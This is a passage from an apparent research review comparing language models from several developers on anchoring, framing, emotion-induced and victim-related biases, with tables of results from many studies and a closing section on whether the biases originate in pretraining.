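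The model's own estimate is the same whichever anchor it is given, so it cancels out when we subtract one log answer from the other. The difference is w times the gap between the log anchors, so the anchoring index equals w. A model whose estimate is as uncertain as that of its source should therefore score 0.5, which is in the usual human range. A model that already has the answer should score 0, and one with no information about it should score close to 1.

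A randomly generated number contains no information about fjords or clocks, so a model should give it no weight. An anchoring index of 0.5 is always a mistake when the anchor is random, but it can be ideal reasoning when the anchor comes from a good source, so only the response to an irrelevant anchor is clear evidence of bias.

AnchorBench, a set of anchoring tests by Borjigin, Hermann, Cyron and Aydin (2026), separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones across several kinds of prompt, according to Jhang. Jhang also uses the same numbers for both kinds of anchor. In one version of a question, the number is presented as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, and the model has to answer whether the true value is higher or lower. In the other version, the same number is attributed to a "reliable reference source". Subtracting the first version's anchoring index from the second's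 shows how much more the number influences a model's answer when it is attributed to the source.

Jhang put 50 such questions, 30 of them from Huang and colleagues' collection, to five models: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and its open model gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Jhang ran at both a low and a high setting. The models varied in how they responded to the two kinds of anchor. With random anchors, the average index was about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B and 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b. Since the high anchor is 2.25 times the low one, Qwen3-8B's typical answer was more than twice as large after the high anchor as after the low one, while gpt-oss-120b's differed by about 3 percent.

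GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices for random anchors, and neither Sonnet's nor gpt-oss-120b's was statistically distinguishable from zero. When asked for one estimate, Qwen seemed badly anchored and several other models hardly at all, but the size of this gap depends heavily on the form of the question. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead, Qwen's index fell to 0.34 and gpt-oss-120b's rose to 0.20. That made Qwen's index less than twice gpt-oss-120b's, compared with 24 times when the models gave one estimate.

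### Knowing the answer

Another problem with this comparison is that GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so well on the practice questions without an anchor that Jhang dropped their anchoring results from the formal tests. An anchor is unlikely to change an answer that a model can recall, so such questions can't show whether the model would be biased if it had to guess.

How strongly a model anchors can depend on the type of question. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on two kinds. On ordinary general-knowledge questions, the median anchoring index was 0, meaning no anchoring. On questions about invented quantities, which no model could know, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model gave back roughly the number it had just seen. Naming the effect in the prompt did not reduce it.

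People tend to fall between ignoring the anchor and copying it. They know something about most of the questions in such tests, but the anchor still moves them part of the way. An average over many questions can hide this difference, because a model that ignores the anchor on half the questions and copies it on the other half will score about 0.5, as people do. Its average bias would match theirs in direction and size, even though it doesn't behave like them on any single question.

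Confidence, rather than knowledge, may be what protects a model from anchoring. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarizes work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confident, even if they were wrong. A difference between two developers' models on the same anchoring test therefore partly reflects how confident each model is in its answers.

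### Same direction, different sizes

Huang and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by using unfamiliar questions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, drafted them from human examples. People then filtered the drafts, looked up the true values and checked that the models could not already give them. The resulting collection, SynAnchors, has two parts. In the first 60 questions, the model compares the answer with an anchor and then gives its own figure, as in the fjord example. In the other 40, the anchor is plainly irrelevant. For example, the model is told that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then asked for the weight of a pelican.

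The researchers tested 11 models, usually running each question 100 times per condition, though budget limits cut this to 30 for Qwen3 235B in the first part. They report the plain anchoring index for the first part and, for the second, the average relative change in the answer when the irrelevant number is present, written here as a fraction. They count a question as anchored if the effect is statistically significant and exceeds a cutoff of 0.4 for the index or 0.2 for the change.

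| Model | Index, related anchor | Change, irrelevant number | Questions anchored, both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.50 | 0.54 | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 57.1% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.59 | 0.30 | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.23 | 40.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 0.23 | 51.1% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.33 | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 0.27 | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 0.16 | 37.0% |
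| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.11 | 27.3% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 0.08 | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.28 | 0.11 | 25.0% |

Every model was anchored on at least a fifth of the questions. The models with 7 or 8 billion parameters allow a rough comparison of developers. Mistral 7B followed related anchors much more than Falcon 3 7B did, but Falcon's answers changed more when the number was irrelevant. So Mistral is not simply the more anchored of the two. It may just be readier to take a hint. (At least 10 percent of Falcon's results in the first part were invalid, so its index there is less certain.)

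These figures don't show whether a model moved toward the anchor or away from it, because Huang and colleagues take absolute values. Ordinary random variation between two answers also adds to the change in the second part, so the smallest models may look especially suggestible partly because their answers are erratic.

*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measures how an anchor changes the probabilities that six open models assign to each possible answer, rather than collecting their answers. The probabilities mostly shifted toward the anchor, as people's estimates do, but the size of the shift varied substantially between models.

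A test on a practical task gives a similar picture. Companies often use language models as judges to score text, and a judge may see the score that the text received earlier. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt said that the text was a revision and gave a "prior score", which the researchers had drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99. The average score fell in all eight models, and in seven the fall was statistically clear:

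| Model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 (not clear) |

A score of 4 meant acceptance, so these shifts could change whether a text was accepted. Claude's acceptance rate was 22 percentage points lower with the false history than without it.

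However, this may not be anchoring in the strict sense. The prompt presented the prior score as genuine, so a judge could reasonably take it as a second opinion. It also mentioned earlier attempts, which could lower a judge's expectations without any number. If the number itself were lowering the scores, a prior score of 1 should lower them more than a prior score of 3. Kapetanovic and colleagues examined the probabilities behind the scores and found that adding the false history made a large difference, while changing the prior score made comparatively little. This pattern, which was clearest in GPT-4.1, is roughly what we would expect if the model had inferred that someone had already rejected the text.

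Anchoring differed most sharply between developers in a proofreading task. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) gave six models 123 short passages containing three to seven errors each. One prompt stated an error count two above the true number, and another stated a count two below it. The two GPT and two Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors with the high count than with the low one. Dividing by the four-error difference between the prompts gives a plain anchoring index of 0.82 to 0.94. For the two Gemini models, the index was only about 0.04 to 0.05.

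GPT-4o found one of the four errors in a passage when the prompt didn't say how many there were. When the prompt said there were six, it reported the same error and five false ones, including spaces that were not there.

Yang warns that this could be instruction following or imitation instead of anchoring. The user states the number as a fact and tells the model to find that many errors, which is quite different from spinning a wheel of fortune. The Gemini results also don't prove that Google's models resist anchors in general. Both Gemini models reported two to three errors too few on average whatever the prompt said, so they may have tended strongly to report few errors.

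*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, a small study, concluded that anchoring is not universal. It ran a pricing scenario 20 times per condition on each of five models. The anchoring index was 13 percent for GPT-4o and 6 percent for GPT-4.5. The other three models each gave the same price in all 40 runs, whatever the anchor. But the study tested only one scenario, and an anchor might well affect those models in another.

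When a number changes the answer of a model from any of these families, it usually pulls the answer toward the number. The size of the effect varies widely. The index for random anchors alone runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and the order of the developers changes from task to task. Claude and GPT models moved most in the judging and proofreading tests but little when the number came from Jhang's random generator. The tests used different versions of the models, so the comparison is loose, but we would expect this contrast if the models respond mainly to numbers that look informative.

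### Do stronger models anchor less?

Huang and colleagues' table suggests that larger models and reasoning models are less susceptible to anchoring. The two large reasoning models were anchored on the fewest questions, and GPT-4o was anchored on fewer than GPT-4o mini. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) instructed models playing sellers to use anchoring in price negotiations and found that reasoning models were less susceptible. In Jhang's results for random anchors, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen also showed far more anchoring than the larger models.

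The best-known evidence against this is Lou and Sun's *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They asked the models 62 questions and added hints, including facts, expert opinions and irrelevant remarks. According to Jhang's summary, anchoring persisted in the stronger GPT models, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the anchor eliminated it. Collecting hints from several angles, so that no single one dominated, did help.

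Some newer models also anchor. *Value Leakage* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8, at a high reasoning setting, estimation questions in which the outcome of a bet depended on whether the answer fell below a stated threshold. Its answers were usually much higher when the threshold was high than when it was low, although the good outcome required an answer below the threshold in both cases. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' judging test, anchors shifted the judgments of GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet much more than those of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The effect did not change steadily with size within the Llama family, where the smallest model shifted most and the middle one least.

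Much of this conflict may come from differences in the kind of anchor. Lou and Sun's facts and expert opinions are informative, and a threshold in a bet or an earlier judge's score can look informative too. A stronger model might follow such numbers because it is better at recognizing a hint, while a weaker model might look less biased only because it didn't understand the hint. Random numbers avoid this problem because they give no information about the answer, and in Jhang's test the larger models mostly ignored them.

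Stronger models have memorized more facts, so they will look less anchored on any test of factual recall, even if they anchor just as much when unsure. A fair comparison would use questions whose answers no model has memorized.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports an anchoring test of only one model, an AI decision model called Jev. The test adapts an experiment in which experienced legal professionals gave longer sentences after rolling a higher total on two dice. Jev read the same description of a shoplifting case each time, preceded by a statement of the total of two dice. It gave longer sentences on average after a 9 than after a 3, although the dice clearly had nothing to do with the case. Jev is not careless in general, since it chose the right answer in all 500 attempts at each of nine trick questions whose obvious answer is wrong. But the sentencing task has no correct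 answer to recall.

This would fit the explanation that irrelevant numbers have little effect on stronger models when they can work out or remember the answer, but still influence them when they have to make a judgment. The judging test only partly fits. Prior scores had almost no effect on code review, where a judge can check the work, but they lowered the scores for factual answers by 0.34 points on average, slightly more than for creative writing. This doesn't refute the explanation, because a judge could have taken the prior scores for real information. A proper test would give random numbers to weak and strong models from several families, on judgment questions like Jev's.

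## Do framing and emotion sway every model family in the same way?

Unlike an anchor, which adds a number to the prompt, a frame only changes how the prompt describes the same facts. In recent tests of gain and loss wording, models from every developer changed some of their answers when the frame changed, usually in the same direction as people but by very different amounts. The evidence on emotion is more limited, and the most detailed study covers only three model families. All of the research on emotion concerns how models respond to emotional material, not whether they feel emotion.

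### Two kinds of framing

Risky-choice framing, as in the "Asian disease" problem, affects a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. In attribute framing, a person judges one thing described by either its good side or its bad side. For example, Suri and colleagues asked about a medicine and mentioned either the patients who improved or those who did not.

Negative wording can have opposite effects in risky choices and attribute framing. In a risky choice, loss wording makes people more willing to gamble. In attribute framing, negative wording makes people think less of the thing described, so they become less willing to try a risky treatment. A model family could show one effect but not the other, and a single "framing" score might not show which. For instance, the framing questions in *The Bias is in the Details* include one about a surgeon's success rate, which is attribute framing,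 while Bini and colleagues' $500 question is a risky choice.

### Lives saved and lives lost

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested risky-choice framing in models from four developers. The 11,519 choices came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The tests took place in November 2026, but the models date from 2024 and 2025.

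Each of the four scenarios puts 600 units of something at risk: people in an outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, city equipment in a storm, or hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option keeps a third for certain, and the risky option keeps either everything or nothing. In the outbreak and the storm, the gamble succeeds one time in three, so both options keep 200 units on average. In the other two scenarios, the chance of success is between 10 and 50 percent. Either option is acceptable, but a model that switches between them when only the wording changes is inconsistent.

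The framing gap is how much more often, in percentage points, a model chooses the safe option with gain wording than with loss wording. The original scenarios used gain wording for the outbreak and the fund, and loss wording for the storm and the wildfire. A model that chooses the safe option for lives and money but gambles with equipment and trees would therefore seem to show a framing effect, even if the wording did not affect its choices. To rule this out, Chandramouli and Gernand wrote a mirrored version of each scenario with the opposite wording. In the mirrored outbreak, "200 people are saved for certain" became "400 people will die for certain".

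Suppose gain wording raises the share of safe choices by f points, and that share is t points higher for the outbreak and the fund than for the storm and the wildfire. The original scenarios then give a gap of f + t, because the two effects add. The mirrored scenarios give f − t, because the effects oppose each other. The average of the two gaps is f, the effect of the wording alone.

Before choosing, a model could sometimes open a few of seven information cards about the options, with names such as "Cost" and "Worst case". These are the averaged gaps, in percentage points, with the share of safe choices shown for the condition without cards:

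| Model | Safe choices, gain / loss, no cards | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |

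(The gaps come from unrounded percentages.)

Without cards, all six models chose the safe option far more often under gain wording than under loss wording, as people do. Each model's gap was at least 23 points in both the original and the mirrored scenarios, so differences between the topics cannot explain the effect. Four models had a larger gap than the 50 points in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment and two had a smaller one, though the comparison is rough because the scenarios differ.

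The size of a model's gap also depends on the exact phrasing. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario that kept the numbers and the gain or loss wording. Without cards, the gap varied across the three versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. The six models' gaps span 52 points, so a ranking of developers based on one wording would mean little.

### Did more information help?

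The gap was smaller with two cards than with none in every model, but there are several reasons to doubt that this means information protects against framing.

Adding cards also changed the format of the test. Without cards, a model answered right after reading the scenario, whereas with cards it first chose which ones to open and then answered in a second turn. The extra turn might have changed the answers by itself. The two-card and four-card conditions share a format, and the models diverged between them. The gap shrank by about 7 to 13 points in four models but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 235B and 30 points in GPT-4o mini.

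Most of the content on the cards also counts against the gamble. In the outbreak, the safe program takes effect immediately and has mild, well-documented side effects, while the risky one takes about two weeks and has unknown side effects. Most models already chose the safe option almost every time under gain wording, so a push toward safety could raise safe choices only under loss wording. That would shrink the gap even if a model remained just as sensitive to the frame. The "Benefits" card also describes outcomes as saved and the "Worst case" card describes them as lost, so a model that opened both saw both frames. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

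Much of the gap remaining in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from a single scenario, the outbreak in which 400 people will die. With cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73 percent of runs of that scenario and GPT-4o in 66 percent, while both chose it in at least 96.7 percent of runs in every other scenario. Excluding the outbreak, the gap with cards was at most 1 point for GPT-4.1 and at most 3 for GPT-4o. The scenario closely resembles Tversky and Kahneman's famous problem, so the models may have learned the usual human answer from discussions of it. They may also be reacting to the mention of deaths.

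A model's developer is a poor predictor of its results with cards. When four cards were available, GPT-4.1 had the smallest gap of the six models and GPT-4o mini had the largest, and both come from OpenAI.

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios to 198 students. When they had opened at most one card, the students chose the safe option 69 percent of the time under gain wording and 49 percent under loss wording. But they never saw the mirrored versions, and the two gain scenarios always came first, so this difference mixes the effect of wording with those of topic, order and perhaps fatigue. It is too uncertain to show whether the models are more susceptible than people.

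None of the six models comes from Anthropic, and none reasoned before answering. The lack of reasoning may matter a good deal, because Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik found in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* that framing affected the risky choices of conversational models but not those of reasoning models.

### One option described in two ways

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,880 prompts in which a user asks for advice about a single plan and states its chance of success or failure. The prompts come from 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one scenario, the user is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60 percent chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40 percent chance that there won't be one. The model answers yes, no or uncertain and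 rates the risk from 1 to 5. This is closer to attribute framing than to risky-choice framing, because the model evaluates one option rather than choosing between a sure outcome and a gamble.

Across seven models, the recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4 percent of cases. Only 0.63 percent of cases were direct reversals between yes and no. All the other changes were into or out of "uncertain":

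| Model | Recommendation changed | Yes–no reversal | Rise in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.2% | 0.2% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% | 0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.3% | 2.0% | 0.73 |

Of the 2,153 recommendations that changed in Zhang and colleagues' study, 1,301 went from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". So at least 92 percent of the changes made the advice less favorable to the plan. The average risk rating also rose under loss wording in all seven models. Three people who did not know which wording a model had been given agreed that the responses to loss wording presented the plan as riskier, by about a quarter of a point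 on a five-point scale.

The models therefore shift in the same direction here too, and it is the usual one for attribute framing. Loss wording made the models more cautious about a plan, while in Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios it made models gamble. Neither study shows that loss wording makes language models bolder or more timid in general.

Apart from GPT-4o mini, the models changed their recommendations at fairly similar rates, between 22 and 33 percent. OpenAI's three models differ from one another more than the other developers' models do. The ranking is not very stable. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and retested three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its recommendation in 32.0 percent of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 14.1 percent, which reverses their order in the table.

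In the retest, most of the difference between answers to the gain and loss versions came from the wording rather than random variation. When the three models answered the same conversational prompt repeatedly, pairs of answers differed 7.1 percent of the time, compared with 34.3 percent when one answer was to the gain version and the other to the loss version.

Zhang and colleagues then tried stating both probabilities in every prompt, which reduced the changes to 6.7 percent. Both versions of a prompt then contain the same sentence about the probabilities, so the remaining changes are mostly ordinary variation between answers. The remedy is useful for someone building an advice service, but it doesn't show that the models themselves became less sensitive to framing. Telling the models to ignore the framing, which left the two wordings different, reduced the changes only to 22.8 percent.

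Some of the sensitivity may also be reasonable. Anchoring research has the same difficulty, since a number in a question can be a hint. A user who chooses to mention the 40 percent chance of failure may be worried about it. That worry could justify a gentler or more cautious answer, though it is harder to see why the plan itself should become riskier.

The two studies also suggest that a model family can respond very differently to the two kinds of framing. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters had the second-largest gap in Chandramouli and Gernand's test without cards, while another Qwen3 model of that size changed its advice least often in Zhang and colleagues' test. These are different versions, and the second wrote out its reasoning before giving advice, so the contrast might come from the reasoning rather than the kind of frame. GPT-4o mini was highly susceptible in both studies.

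### Framing in natural sentences

Both of those studies used artificial scenarios, and the advice study had no human choices for comparison. *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* (Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky, 2025) used 1,000 real sentences that were clearly positive or negative, each rewritten in a more positive or negative light. Its dataset, WildFrame, includes people's judgments of how positive or negative the rewritten sentences are. This kind of rewording is again closer to attribute framing.

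All eleven models in the study responded to the rewriting much as people did, with correlations of at least 0.52 between their responses and people's. These correlations are stronger evidence of resemblance than an average shift in the same direction, because a correlation can be high only if the models tend to move most where people do. Both people and models also responded more to positive rewriting than to negative. But a correlation of 0.52, the lowest in the study, accounts for only about 27 percent of the variation, so a model could still respond to many particular sentences differently from people. Rewording a natural sentence without changing its meaning is also harder than turning "60 percent succeed" into "40 percent fail", and a different judgment is not a mistake if the meaning has changed.

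### A vote with two wordings

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) covered far more models, 82 from 11 families, but used only one pair of prompts and a different kind of frame. In an imaginary vote, every living person must choose A or B. Anyone who chooses A survives, but those who choose B die unless enough other people also choose B. One prompt emphasizes the individual and begins with the fact that choosing A guarantees survival. The other emphasizes the group and includes the fact that everyone survives if more than half choose B.

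Each model answered each prompt 20 times. Overall, the share of replies choosing B rose from 4.3 percent with the individual wording to 68.8 percent with the group wording:

| Family | Models | Chose B, individual wording | Chose B, group wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Llama | 7 | 0% | 85% |
| Doubao (from ByteDance) | 4 | 0% | 84% |
| Kimi (from Moonshot AI) | 3 | 0% | 80% |
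| Claude | 14 | 0% | 71% |
| GPT | 18 | 9% | 71% |
| Qwen | 15 | 5% | 71% |
| Grok (from xAI) | 3 | 3% | 68% |
| GLM (from Z.AI) | 8 | 4% | 46% |
| Gemini | 4 | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 25% | 35% |

Every family's answers shifted in the same direction, though DeepSeek's change was not statistically significant. The percentages understate Claude's change because it often avoided choosing. When it did choose, it favored A in all 210 replies with the individual wording and B in all 200 replies with the group wording, a reversal as complete as Mistral's.

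Models from different developers widely agree here, but this is weak evidence of a shared human bias. Wang and Zhang did not give the vote to people, so there is no human result for comparison. Their prompts are also not quite equivalent in practice. The individual wording states that A is safe, while a reader of the group wording has to infer it, and the models had to answer with one letter. A model that chose B may have failed to make the inference. Consistent with this, under the group wording, models chose B in only 25 percent of replies with a visible reasoning trace, compared with 81 percent of other replies. Some families also include few models. DeepSeek's apparent resistance rests on three, and 20 nearly identical runs of one prompt provide less evidence than 20 different prompts would.

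### Liking something and judging its risk

Framing may affect people partly through emotion, since "400 people will die" is more upsetting than "200 people will be saved". *Affect Risk and Decision Making*, a review of research on emotion and risk, distinguishes "risk as feelings", our fast, instinctive reactions to danger, from "risk as analysis", our use of logic and deliberation.

Under the affect heuristic, people who like something tend to judge it both safer and more beneficial, though the two judgments ought to be separate. In financial markets, investors usually demand higher returns for taking larger risks. An essay in the online collection Read the Sequences describes a study by Ganzach in which financial analysts expected higher returns from riskier stocks when they knew the stocks. When the stocks were unfamiliar, the analysts tended to rate each one as either good all round,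 with low risk and high returns, or bad all round.

Researchers could test a model for the same habit by repeating the experiment by Finucane and colleagues. They would give it a paragraph describing only the benefits of a technology and check whether its rating of the risk falls. Ganzach's comparison would also suit language models, because invented companies would be unfamiliar to all of them. No study appears to have run either test on models from several developers.

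In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026), models chose between a safe investment and a risky one after seeing images unrelated to the payoffs. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points. The images barely changed the models' stated estimates of how likely the risky investment was to be good, which stayed close to the correct values.

This differs somewhat from the affect heuristic, in which a pleasant feeling changes people's judgment of the risk itself. Zheng's models chose differently while their stated judgment of the odds stayed about the same. A test can therefore give opposite results depending on whether it measures judgments or choices. Zheng attributes the effect to the positive or negative tone of what the model retrieves from its training, and found that the effect varied with the model's confidence and reasoning ability.

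### Inducing an emotion

Researchers can also try to put a model into an emotional state to see whether its decisions change. In an early example, *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues, 2023) gave six models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure anxiety. The models' scores were comparable to people's. Prompts written to induce anxiety changed the scores and increased prejudices such as racism and ageism on a separate test, with larger increases when the text was more anxious. The study suggested that the emotional tone of a prompt can affect unrelated answers, although these prejudices are not errors of judgment like anchoring.

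In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested how emotion affects a much wider range of decisions. They used small and medium-sized open models from three families: Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and Olmo 3 (from the Allen Institute for AI) with 7 billion. One of their two methods for inducing emotion was a prompt that told the model to pretend to be a person feeling, say, fear, and described the feeling.

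The other method changes the model's internal calculations. As a model reads and writes, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Tak and colleagues used a set of texts labeled by emotion to find the direction in which the hidden states for, say, fearful text differ from those for neutral text. They then added this direction to the hidden state h while the model was working:

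new h = h + β × v/‖v‖

Here v is the direction for the emotion, ‖v‖ is its length, and β sets the strength of the push.

In one task, a model chose between a sure amount and a gamble, such as $20 for certain or a 40 percent chance of $55, which is worth $22 on average. In studies of people, fear reduces risk-taking and anger increases it. Without any induced emotion, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 nearly always picked the option worth more on average. When the prompt described fear, it almost never gambled, whatever the payoff, and milder wording made little difference. When the prompt described anger, it took gambles even when they were worth less than the sure amount. Changing the model's hidden states shifted its choices in the same directions but more gradually, and it still responded to the payoffs.

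The fear direction and the fear prompt similarly differed in their effects on loss aversion. In coin-toss gambles, the Qwen3 model normally gave losses about the same weight as gains. Adding the fear direction raised the weight of losses to as much as 1.5 times that of gains, while the fear prompt made the model reject every gamble. People also become more sensitive to losses when afraid, but they can still accept bets.

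The three families agreed on some of the other tasks. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. People reject unfair offers more often when they are sad or disgusted, and so did most of the models. The main exception was the ordinary chat version of Olmo 3. Tak and colleagues suggest that this agreement may arise because the game is so well known that its results are in the training data.

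Angry people recommend less public assistance for those in financial difficulty, but models from several families often recommended more after anger was induced. Their "anger" may have been closer to outrage on behalf of the poor.

On other tasks the families diverged. Anger leads people to assign more blame and harsher punishment. In the Olmo 3 models, prompts describing anger produced this effect weakly or inconsistently, while changes to the models' hidden states produced it comparatively strongly. Sadness makes people less averse to gambles with unknown odds. Adding the sadness direction had the same effect on the smaller Qwen3 and the reasoning version of Olmo 3, but the larger Qwen3 behaved erratically. We can't infer from these comparisons which family is more emotional, because the same value of β may affect one model strongly and another weakly.

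The models' written reasoning gives some idea of what the two methods do. After a fear prompt, the larger Qwen3 began by noting that "the user wants me to pretend to be a human experiencing fear", then considered what a frightened person would choose. This is closer to acting than to being afraid, which may explain why the effects were so exaggerated. After a change to its hidden states, the same model wrote "I'm shaking", repeated itself, and lost track of the question. This reads more like fear, but it isn't evidence that the model felt anything, because the added direction came from emotional text and we would expect it to make the model produce such text. Some of the changed choices may also come from confusion, since adding the direction strongly enough made the smaller Qwen3 less responsive to the payoffs.

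### How models rate gains and losses

The widest evidence about feelings comes from a study that only asked models to report them. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had nine models from six developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Moonshot AI) rate how it would feel to win or lose various small sums, from −50 for very unhappy to +50 for very happy. They described each model's ratings with a curve:

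strength of feeling = β × (amount)^ρ

(This β sets the overall height of the curve and is unrelated to the β above.) If ρ is 1, a sum ten times as large feels ten times as strong. If ρ is 0.2, it feels only about 1.6 (10^0.2) times as strong. When the models rated each sum in a separate prompt, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37 in all nine. People's sensitivity also diminishes as amounts grow, but much less steeply. The usual estimate of ρ for people is 0.88, though it comes from choices, not ratings.

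Eight of the nine models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses, which people do not do. People rate the two about equally strongly in this kind of task, and in their choices they give losses about twice the weight of gains. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at the top of the scale and large losses only about halfway to the bottom. Llama 3.1 70B rated small losses more strongly than small gains, but larger gains more strongly than larger losses. A base model, Llama 3.1 405B, also favored gains.

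The ratings depended heavily on the prompt format. When Marks and Vollberg had two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, rate all the sums in one prompt, the ratings became almost proportional to the amounts. The stronger response to gains disappeared in GPT-5 nano and reversed in Kimi K2.5. When the nine models chose between gambles and sure amounts, they weighted losses between 0.88 and 1.59 times as much as gains, so few of them showed the preference for gains that their ratings suggested. In the two models that Marks and Vollberg examined more closely, the ratings did not reliably predict choices better than the sums of money did.

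Marks and Vollberg state that such ratings are not evidence that models feel. A model trained on many descriptions of winning and losing can say how they feel, just as it can describe the taste of a lemon. The ratings would also be unlikely to change so much when several questions are asked at once if they reflected a stable inner state.

### Sympathy for victims

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to one person with a name and a story than to a group described only by a statistic. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) reports that alignment training and reasoning amplify this effect in language models.

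A related bias, the virtuous victim effect, has been easier to compare between developers. People tend to think that someone who has suffered a wrong is more moral than someone who has not. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) measured this effect on a nine-point scale of moral character. In scenarios about minor harm, being a victim raised the rating by 0.5 points for DeepSeek V3.1 (close to the human figure), 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.4 for ChatGPT 5 Thinking, and 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four shifts are in the same direction as in people, but the largest is almost four times the smallest.

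In another set of scenarios from the same study, the rise was 1.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.8 for ChatGPT 5 Thinking, while DeepSeek V3.1 and ChatGPT 5 Instant showed none. Gemini had the strongest effect in both sets, so the difference between models may be a lasting one. But the two versions of ChatGPT 5 differed by 0.8 points on the same scenarios, so even here the developer is a poor predictor of the effect. A model could also rate victims higher without sympathy, if it learned from stories and news reports that writers usually describe them as good people.

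## Do the biases come from pretraining?

If models pick up biases from human writing, as Suri and colleagues conjectured, they should pick up most of them during pretraining. Tests of finished chatbots can't check this, because post-training may have added, removed or altered biases. Itzhak and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on the question so far. They took two base models, trained each on the same two sets of instruction data, and tested whether the resulting biases depended on the base model or the instruction data.

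### Swapping the instruction data

This experiment, which they call cross-tuning, requires models whose developers have published the base model, the instruction data and the training recipe. They chose OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and T5-11B, from Google. The Allen Institute had tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a curated collection of conversations between users and an assistant. Google had tuned T5 on Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks written as single questions and answers.

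The two models suited the experiment because instruction tuning had moved some of their biases in opposite directions:

| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, tuned | T5, base | T5, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

(The certainty effect is a preference for a sure outcome over a gamble worth more on average. Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, not by its logic.)

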